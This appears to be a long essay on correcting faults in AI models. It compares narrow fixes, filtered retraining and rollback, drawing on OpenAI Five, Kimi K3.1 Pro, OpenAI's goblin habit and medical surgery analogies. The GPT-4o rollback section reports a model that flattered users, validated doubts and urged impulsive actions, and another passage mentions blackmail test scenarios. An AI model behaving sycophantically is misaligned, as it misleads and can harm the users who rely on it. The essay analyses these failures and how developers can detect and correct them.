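Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, is a large-scale example of trying to remove one ability while keeping a closely related one. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want them to advance the most dangerous hacking abilities. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. Moonshot says it cut the model's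 hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Coding and hacking abilities are hard to separate because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one. A model that gets better at coding may therefore get better at hacking without being trained to hack. Moonshot AI also did not fully retrain the model on filtered data. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which means the company did not repeat pretraining. Some hacking knowledge may remain from Kimi K3's pretraining, and the new post-training may have made it easier to use.

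Even a perfect filter might leave a model with some hacking ability learned from ordinary code. A model that had exactly unlearned the hacking data would then have the same ability, and the unlearning would still fully meet the formal definition, which concerns only the influence of particular data. Removing that influence is the right goal when someone asks for their records to be deleted. But a developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill cannot fully do so by unlearning or filtering if the model can rebuild the skill from abilities the developer wants to keep.

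## What retraining costs and what it can break

Filtered retraining removed knowledge more durably than RMU did. But it discards every weight in the old model, including those that worked well, and the developer has to pay for the whole pretraining run again.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2, provides an early direct comparison between making many small changes to a model and starting over. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained the system from June 2018 to April 2019, mostly by having it play against itself. It beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

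During those ten months, the game's publisher released new versions with new rules, and OpenAI's team kept adding inputs and actions to the network and once doubled the size of its main layer. Changes like these can alter the shape of the weight matrices or the meaning of their inputs, and the usual response is to start again from random weights. The team instead performed more than twenty "surgeries", about one every two weeks, to carry the trained weights over into the changed network.

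The aim was to preserve the model's skill while its network changed, whereas a correction is meant to change behaviour. Preserving skill is easy in the simplest case. Suppose one unit computes 3*a* + 2*b*, and the team wants to add a third input *c*, such as the time until a bonus appears on the map. If *c* gets a weight of zero, the unit's output stays the same, and later training moves the weight away from zero only if *c* is useful.

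Other changes had side effects. When the team first let the model control "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price, the model used it worse than the hand-written rule had. The model then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its skill dropped. The team learned to introduce such features gradually, in a growing share of the training games, and to slow down if skill fell, but many attempted surgeries still failed.

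Removing parts was also difficult with this method, so obsolete ones stayed in the network. One was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment. While looking into a failed surgery, a team member found that with all of them set to zero, the network won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The team never worked out why zero was special.

After the championship, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final version of the game and the network. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five at the time of the championship match. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. Both figures leave out the compute used to play the training games. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had stopped improving. The team ended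 Rerun's training at that point but believed it would have kept improving.

So the fresh start gave a much stronger player for about a fifth of the compute. Berner and colleagues still defend surgery, estimating that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project from ten months to 40, though they concede that they would probably have made fewer changes. Compute might have grown by a similar factor, since twenty runs the size of Rerun would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times OpenAI Five's total. That figure is probably too high, because an early restart would have had to match only the skill the model had at the time. Surgery also let the team move to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, when there was no time to retrain from scratch.

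Their other argument seems stronger to me than the arithmetic.

Rerun depended on the network design, inputs and training settings that the team had worked out over the previous ten months, so nobody could have run it at the start.

The experiment has only one run of each kind, and they differed in more than surgery. OpenAI Five also went through many experimental training settings, some of which the team later reversed, while Rerun followed a simple schedule based on what had worked. Either the surgery or the training settings could explain why OpenAI Five levelled off lower than Rerun. The result still suggests that it is sensible for a developer to patch a model while working out its requirements and retrain once they have settled.

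Rerun also had a fault that the team had not seen in OpenAI Five. The Divine Rapier is an item that a hero drops on dying, and an enemy can then pick it up. As Rerun's agents began to use it, their skill fell. When the team repeated the training with the item banned, skill kept rising. OpenAI Five had also trained with the Rapier, but only after the team had switched to a reward that all five heroes shared. Berner and colleagues suspect that this order protected it. If so, retraining with everything present from the beginning removed a protection that nobody had planned or known about.

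### The price of a frontier training run

Training a frontier language model takes far more compute than training a system to play Dota. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 7,500 times the figure for OpenAI Five. It also estimates that the training cost $490 million and took 246 million H100 chip-hours, but xAI's public statements are vague and the true figures could be quite different.

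According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of training is growing 3.5-fold each year. On that trend, a run comparable to Grok 4's would cost about $1.7 billion a year later.

The developer also has to wait for the model to retrain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably took between 90 and 165 days to train in 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Training Grok 4 took enough chip-hours to occupy 100,000 chips for about 100 days. The length of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

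These figures cover only the final run, which is a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share of research and development compute at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A developer who retrains with a known recipe can skip much of this work, as Rerun did, but a correction that changes much of the data may require repeating some of the experiments.

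A large company can afford to retrain occasionally. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. But no company would spend a billion dollars to correct one false fact. The behavioural corrections that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents tried took about half an hour each on one chip, though the models were small.

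A developer can get some of the benefit of full retraining more cheaply. It can include the correction in the next model, which it was going to train anyway, although users have to live with the fault until then. Or it can repeat only the post-training. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute needed to train the underlying model.

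### Answers that the new model loses

A retrained model can score higher than the old one and still fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. Researchers call such a case a *negative flip*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures them with the

negative flip rate = (questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (questions the old model got right).

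Average scores only loosely constrain the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 850. If the new model's 150 errors are all on questions the old model also got wrong, the share is zero. If they are all on questions the old model got right, it is 150/800, or about 19%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, it is 15%. A developer who knows only that accuracy rose by five points can't tell these cases apart, but a company whose software relies on the old answers will notice the difference.

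One reason for negative flips is that many correct answers are only narrowly correct. A classifier scores each possible answer and picks the highest, and the *margin* is the gap between the right answer's score and its nearest rival's. If a picture of a wolf scores 5.1 for "wolf" and 5.0 for "dog", a slight change in the weights can reverse the result. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the margins for old categories when an image classifier learns new ones. This reduces negative flips but can make the model worse at the new categories. Retraining involves some of the same tension as editing facts, where protecting old knowledge left less room for new.

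Developers would benefit from predicting which questions a new version will get wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal* tests whether signals available while a model runs improve such predictions, and finds that none does so everywhere. Developers therefore have to run the new model on the old cases, and they can check only those that someone has kept.

### The same recipe twice

Retraining changes some answers even when the developer keeps the same training recipe. A number called the *seed* sets the random starting weights and the data order, so two runs with different seeds produce different models.

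On average, these models are about equally good. In one experiment from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers pretrained a model with 300 million weights five times, varying the starting weights and the data order. The final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of only 0.0082. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, that is a difference of less than 1% in perplexity.

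The models still make different mistakes. The same researchers found that averaging the predictions of several such models gave better results, which could not happen if the predictions were identical. Varying only the data order produced nearly as much spread in the loss (0.0072) as varying everything. Filtered retraining removes documents, which changes what the model reads and when, so reusing the old starting weights would not reproduce the old model without the unwanted knowledge.

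In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used KL divergence to measure how much such runs disagree. The runs first became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models went through this last stage faster, and the smallest never completed it. Agreement was less reliable on rare words and on content words such as nouns than on common words such as "the". Two runs may therefore write equally fluent English but differ on an obscure name.

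Occasionally a whole run goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Most behaved very consistently, but a few were outliers. An outlier is easy to recognise among 50 runs, but a developer who has paid a billion dollars for a single run can compare it only with older models.

Repeating only the post-training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated a fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions. The usual margin of error for a test of that size was 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. They had previously treated smaller differences as evidence that one recipe was better than another. If a developer repeats post-training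 once and a measure of bad behaviour falls by four points, the new examples may not have caused the drop.

### Faults that retraining repeats

Retraining gives the model new weights, but a fault often comes from the data or the reward. If those stay the same, the retrained model will probably learn the fault again. Similarly, removing a kidney stone, whether by keyhole or open surgery, doesn't change the patient's tendency to form stones.

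Flattery shows how this can happen through the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a scoring program to people's choices and trains the model towards high-scoring answers. A penalty with strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If there are only two possible answers, one flattering and one frank, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

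odds of flattery after = odds before × e^(*s*/β),

where *s* is the difference between the two scores. Suppose people choose the flattering answer 60% of the time. The scores that fit this best differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and with β at 0.1 the odds of flattery rise about 58-fold. A model that flattered users 10% of the time before this stage will then do so 86% of the time. Now suppose the developer repeats pretraining and is lucky enough to get a model that starts at 5%. After the same post-training, it will flatter users 75% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but a mild preference in the reward can easily outweigh a better starting point.

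A reward can also fail to reflect a fault. OpenAI Five was rewarded for things like collecting resources, as well as for winning. Setting the 128 leftover numbers to zero made it win more games but barely changed its reward, which is probably why ten months of training had not produced the improvement.

Often nobody knows which training examples caused the problem. A developer who retrained a model on Dubiński and colleagues' recipes without noticing the poisonous fish dishes could expect the same hidden misalignment as before. Filtered retraining works better because it changes the data, but its success depends on how well the filter finds the examples that caused the problem.

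Faults can also pass from an old model to a new one through text the old model wrote. Developers train on synthetic data, and the web now contains a lot of AI writing. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, though Denain and Wu put little weight on the evidence for this, or GLM-5 may have picked up the name from AI-generated text online. Either way, a trait of one company's model could have reached another's without any shared weights. OpenAI's models also inherited a fault, a habit of bringing up goblins.

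### Retraining compared with open surgery

A patient is the same person after open surgery, but retraining from scratch produces a new model that is more like a sibling of the old one. It has the old model's abilities only to the extent that similar training produces them again.

This makes the second premise of the argument from surgery, that a narrow intervention does less harm elsewhere, easier to satisfy than it first appears. A fair test would count the correct answers lost through retraining as well as those lost through an edit, but researchers often count every answer an edit changes as damage and leave out the damage from retraining. If an edit spoils 2% of the old model's correct answers and retraining spoils 10%, the edit does less harm by this measure, though a few of its errors might be serious enough to make it more harmful overall.

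It also weakens the case for treating retraining as the safe option when a small correction fails. Surgeons who returned to open hysterectomy after LACC could rely on that operation's long record, but a retrained model has no record, and months of safe use of the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one. The developer has to test the new model for the original fault and for the loss of things the old model did well. Those tests can draw on experience with the old model, but they would have missed a problem like Rerun's with the Divine Rapier, so the new model also needs the kind of open-ended testing that developers give a model they have never released before.

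## Starting small and escalating: order, checks and reversal

A developer can try a narrow fix, test the result, and retrain only if the fault is still there. This is *staging*, dividing a correction into steps and using the result of each step to choose the next. Staging doesn't depend on how small the steps are. A single weight edit that nobody checks afterwards is small but not staged, while one of the best-known staged operations in surgery begins with cutting the abdomen open.

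### Conversion to open surgery

Patients whose surgeon converts from keyhole to open surgery do worse than patients whose keyhole operation goes to plan. This comparison is a poor test of starting with the smaller operation, because the difficult cases are the ones surgeons convert. A more useful test is whether the converted patients would have done better with open surgery from the start.

De Neree tot Babberich, van Groningen and colleagues (2018), in *Laparoscopic conversion in colorectal cancer surgery*, compared these groups using Dutch national records of 34,368 planned bowel cancer operations. They called a recovery complicated if a complication led to another procedure, more than 14 days in hospital, or death. Among colon cancer patients, this happened to 11% after completed keyhole surgery, 18% after planned open surgery and 24% after conversion from keyhole to open surgery. After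 the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, weight and tumour stage, the odds of a complicated recovery were about 1.5 times as high after conversion as after planned open surgery, but death rates did not clearly differ. Among rectal cancer patients, neither complicated recoveries nor deaths clearly differed between these two groups.

So the failed first attempt probably did the colon patients some harm. Starting with keyhole surgery still looks like a good policy, because surgeons had to switch to open surgery in only about one operation in ten. Of all the patients who started with keyhole surgery, including those whose surgeons switched, 12% had a complicated recovery. The raw figures overstate the advantage over open surgery, because the open-surgery patients were older and sicker.

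The timing of the conversion mattered too. Compared with planned open surgery, the odds of a complicated recovery were 1.35 times as high when the surgeon converted within 30 minutes, and 1.81 times as high when the surgeon converted later. Patients did especially badly when the surgeon converted because of an injury or bleeding rather than a poor view. *An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion from minimally invasive to open* similarly distinguishes pre-emptive from reactive conversion, and recommends a low threshold for the pre-emptive kind. De Neree tot Babberich and colleagues think early conversion shouldn't count as a failure. If a hospital did count it as one, its surgeons would have a reason to delay converting.

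American data on rectal cancer leave it unclear whether converting from keyhole to open surgery leads to more complications than planning open surgery from the start. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally invasive converted to open versus upfront open surgeries for rectal cancer*, matched 400 converted patients with 400 who had planned open surgery. Complications occurred in 48.8% of the converted patients and 42.8% of the others, and the median hospital stay was six days after conversion and seven after planned open surgery. Ma and colleagues conclude that the outcomes are similar and that surgeons should try keyhole surgery first. But the study is too small to rule out an increase in complications of more than ten percentage points. *Assessing the role of robotic proctectomy in obese patients*, which used the same national database but did not match the patients, reports complications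 in 50.8% after conversion and 41.3% after planned open surgery.

Surgeons can convert to open surgery in time because they can usually see that the keyhole approach isn't working. In the Dutch records, the main reason for conversion was difficulty exposing the operating area. In *Ten-year outcomes of a randomised trial of laparoscopic versus open surgery*, ten of the 34 conversions during surgery were made because the tumour was fixed to its surroundings. The surgeons in LACC had no such warning, because the cancer came back long after the operation and the early studies had looked reassuring. Starting small and escalating helps only when someone notices the failure while a larger intervention can still correct it.

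Doctors can also plan the escalation in advance. When dead tissue in an inflamed pancreas becomes infected, the *step-up approach* starts with antibiotics or a drain, and doctors remove the dead tissue only if the patient doesn't improve. *Endoscopic Ultrasound-Guided Drainage of Pancreatic Fluid Collections* describes the PANTER trial, which randomly assigned patients to this approach or to open surgery. The step-up patients had fewer major complications, with no significant difference in deaths. A later trial, POINTER, assigned 104 patients to immediate or postponed drainage. According to *Surgical Treatment of Necrotizing Pancreatitis*, 39% of the postponed group never needed a drain, so starting with a drain instead of antibiotics would have put them through an unnecessary procedure.

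### Damage control surgery

Some injured patients are too unstable to survive a full repair. *Damage control surgery* divides their treatment into three stages.

1. The surgeon opens the abdomen, stops the bleeding and any leak from the bowel, and leaves the other injuries for later.
2. Intensive care staff warm the patient and correct the acidity and poor clotting of the blood.
3. The surgeon operates again to make the lasting repairs.

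The first operation is meant to keep the patient alive until a proper repair is safe. It is short, but it is not minimally invasive.

*Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions* (Roberts, Bobrovitz and colleagues, 2021) found surprisingly weak evidence for damage control surgery. In an early study of 46 patients, 22 had injuries to a major abdominal blood vessel and at least two abdominal organs. Among those 22, the odds of survival were about 27 times as high after damage control as after immediate full repair, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.8 to almost 1,300. A later study of 222 patients, which adjusted for 17 characteristics, found a death rate 18 percentage points higher after damage control. Neither figure reliably estimates the benefit. Surgeons tend to choose damage control for patients who seem close to death, and adjustment may not fully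 correct for that.

The review identified 59 reasons that surgeons had given for choosing damage control, and only six had evidence that the choice improved outcomes. Across 12 American trauma centres, the share of patients needing urgent abdominal surgery who had damage control ranged from 33% to 83%, but death rates did not differ significantly between the centres after adjustment. Patients who had damage control developed more sepsis and pneumonia. Roberts and colleagues recommend it only when an immediate full repair is not realistic.

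A randomised trial outside trauma surgery did little to settle the matter. *Prospectively Randomized Controlled Trial on Damage Control Surgery for Perforated Diverticulitis* reports that fewer of the patients who completed the staged treatment went home with a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for bowel contents. The trial found no detectable difference in deaths, but it was too small to show much about them.

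The later stages also depend on hospital resources, since a patient who survives the first operation still needs blood, an intensive care bed and a second operation. *Outcomes of damage control laparotomy after trauma in low and middle-income countries* (Makhadi, Baloyi and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 914 patients and estimated that 38% died, compared with 10% to 25% in studies from rich countries. The estimate was 32% for South Africa and 54% for the other countries. The patients' injuries differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of resources.

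AI developers practice a form of damage control when they add an instruction or a filter to contain a fault quickly. A surgeon has to come back to repair the remaining injuries, but a developer can leave a temporary instruction in place for years, particularly if it hides the symptom well.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models inherited a tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company noticed this fault, traced it and tried several corrections. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem like much of a problem until the launch of GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again.

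Many of the goblins came from one optional personality, called Nerdy, whose standing instruction asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Relative to the number of responses, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality, so removing it could not by itself remove every goblin.

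OpenAI then looked at the reinforcement learning that had shaped the personality. It compared answers to the same problem with and without the two creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that contained the words. This reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the instruction was there.

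Later training could spread the habit further, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A preference that began in one reward could then enter the next model as ordinary training text. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

The explanation is convincing, but OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which would have been to train a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. Something else in the same training run could have partly caused the parallel rise with and without the instruction.

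OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. That was a good result for a very small intervention, but it did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which should help later models. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it launched without the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

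OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and any other animal or creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording. The ban is broader than the fault, since OpenAI had found that most of the models' uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back, so it evidently expected the habit to still be in the weights.

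Retraining GPT-5.5 from scratch to remove a few mentions of goblins would have been absurd, and the temporary instruction was a sensible choice. The delay is more worrying. About four months passed between the first clear sign and the retirement of the personality, even though the symptom was easy to count with a word search. A habit of shading the truth in a user's favour would be much harder to count, and it could pass into the next model in the same way.

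### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, OpenAI had to reverse a more serious change within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes to post-training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change alone could not have revealed this, so a developer who makes several narrow fixes also has to test them together.

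OpenAI tested the combined update before the launch. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the test users liked the model. Since people often enjoy flattery, the test users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe.

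By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Using a quick measure first and a slower, more reliable one second resembles damage control surgery, except that OpenAI's second step was to restore the old version instead of repairing the new one. OpenAI then began work on new fixes and added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

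The rollback was possible because the fault had arrived in a single update and OpenAI still had a recent version that behaved better. The goblin problem, by contrast, had built up over several releases, so OpenAI would have had to give up months of unrelated improvements to return to a model from before GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also decided that behavioural problems should be able to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the measured results look good. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each sent one message a week, a fault in one answer per thousand would appear 500,000 times a week.

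### What a developer can copy and restore

A developer can test a correction on a copy of the model, which a surgeon can't do with a patient. The original remains in service while the developer corrects the copy's weights and compares the two models on the same prompts. The copy takes little storage, about 14 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B at two bytes per weight.

This also makes a failed attempt less harmful. A surgeon who converts to open surgery is operating on a patient who already has the keyhole wounds and perhaps an injury from the first attempt. If a weight edit fails, the developer can discard the edited copy and start again from the original weights, so damage doesn't accumulate as it did in the experiments with thousands of successive edits. The developer can also try 20 corrections side by side and keep the best, but that one then needs new tests, because the best score out of 20 is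 partly luck.

Restoring the saved weights brings back the earlier model exactly, including any fault the update had corrected. The developer also needs to restore the old instructions, filters and surrounding software, since these affect the model's behaviour too.

Reversal works only for things the developer controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people have their own copies, and a corrected version does not replace those copies. Restoring the earlier GPT-4o could not undo a decision someone had made on the withdrawn version's advice during those few days. An uncorrected model's answers may also already be in another model's training data, as some of the goblins were.

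A test on a copy also can't reproduce everything that happens in use. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback on GPT-4o and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Comparing two copies on a million prepared prompts may not show a developer how a month of flattery affects a user.

### What to check before accepting a narrow fix

A developer who plans to escalate if a small correction fails needs tests that would detect the failure. These should cover the target, nearby cases, unrelated abilities, general behaviour, and how long the correction lasts. The goblins can illustrate most of these tests.

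1. **The target.** The developer measures how often the fault occurs on prompts that played no part in making the fix. For the goblins, this means counting creature metaphors in ordinary conversations. A rare fault needs a large test. If it appears in one answer per thousand, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent answers is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 3,000 clean answers, the chance falls to about 5%.

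2. **Nearby cases.** Some of these should change with the target and others should stay the same. Trolls and ogres should disappear from metaphors about computer bugs, but the model should still answer questions about frogs. The developer should test with and without the Nerdy instruction, and with other cues from the data that caused the fault.

3. **Unrelated abilities.** The developer compares the corrected model with the saved one question by question instead of relying on average scores. For Codex, the questions should include a lot of ordinary programming.

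4. **Broad audits.** People or automated auditors hold long, varied conversations with the model and look for problems that nobody has listed. Training on test-like cases can improve a narrow test without improving a broad audit, as Anthropic found with the blackmail scenarios. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were doing this sort of work, and they came closer to finding the fault than the formal evaluations did.

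5. **Durability.** The developer continues training a copy of the corrected model on ordinary data and repeats the earlier checks. If the aim was to remove knowledge, a relearning test belongs here as well. Someone should also check whether examples of the fault have entered the data for the next model.

The developer should decide beforehand which results would lead to rejection. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad result when the launch is close and everything else looks good.

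Some failures will appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from the way users respond. This monitoring can help people notice a failed fix sooner, but it will miss failures that users enjoy or can't recognise. As a further precaution, OpenAI first released a model for long-running tasks only to a limited group inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company paused access when the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. It then built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

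### When trying the narrow fix first is cheaper

A toy calculation shows how much the case for starting small depends on these checks. Let

- *K*ₙ be the cost of the narrow fix,
- *K*ᵣ be the cost of retraining,
- *p* be the chance that the narrow fix works,
- *q* be the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, and
- *H* be the harm that an unnoticed failure does.

Assume for now that retraining always works. A developer who retrains immediately pays *K*ᵣ. A developer who tries the narrow fix first, and retrains after any failure that the checks detect, has an expected cost of

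*K*ₙ + (1 − *p*)(*qH* + (1 − *q*)*K*ᵣ).

Starting with the narrow fix is therefore cheaper if

*K*ₙ + (1 − *p*)*qH* < *K*ᵣ(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The left side is the cost of the fix plus the expected harm from undetected failures. The right side is the expected saving from not retraining. The developer avoids retraining whenever the fix passes its checks, either because the fix works or because the checks missed a failure.

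Suppose the narrow fix takes 1 unit of effort, retraining takes 100, the fix works 60% of the time, and an unnoticed failure does harm equivalent to 500 units. These numbers are invented only to show how the comparison works.

| Chance that a failure goes unnoticed | Price of trying | Expected saving | Total, narrow fix first | Total, retraining at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 64 | 57 | 100 |
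| 50% | 101 | 80 | 121 | 100 |

In both rows, the fix takes equally few resources and is equally likely to work. Only the quality of the checks differs, and that difference reverses the decision. The break-even point is a *q* of about 37%. When *q* is 50%, a fix that has passed every check still has a 25% chance of being a failure (0.2/0.8), compared with about 6% when *q* is 10%.

Both *p* and *q* are hard to estimate, and the choice of fix affects both. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced the goblins that OpenAI could count but left the habit in the weights. A fix that hides a fault this way makes a failure harder to notice, so the developer should assume a higher *q*.

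The assumption that retraining always works is also too generous. If retraining fails unnoticed 5% of the time, with the same harm of 500, its expected cost rises from 100 to 125. Starting with the narrow fix would cost 126 when *q* is 50%, so the advantage of retraining at once almost disappears.

The calculation also leaves out time. During the months of retraining, the developer has to keep the faulty model in service, withdraw it or apply a narrow fix. That fix only has to be good enough until the next model is ready, provided someone makes sure the lasting correction happens.

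The harm *H* depends partly on whether the developer can still reverse the change. A saved version keeps *H* down, because the developer can restore it within a day or so of discovering the problem. Publishing the weights raises *H*, because the faulty model can keep running on other people's computers. If publication raised *H* from 500 to 5,000 in the original example, the break-even value of *q* would fall from 37% to 3%.
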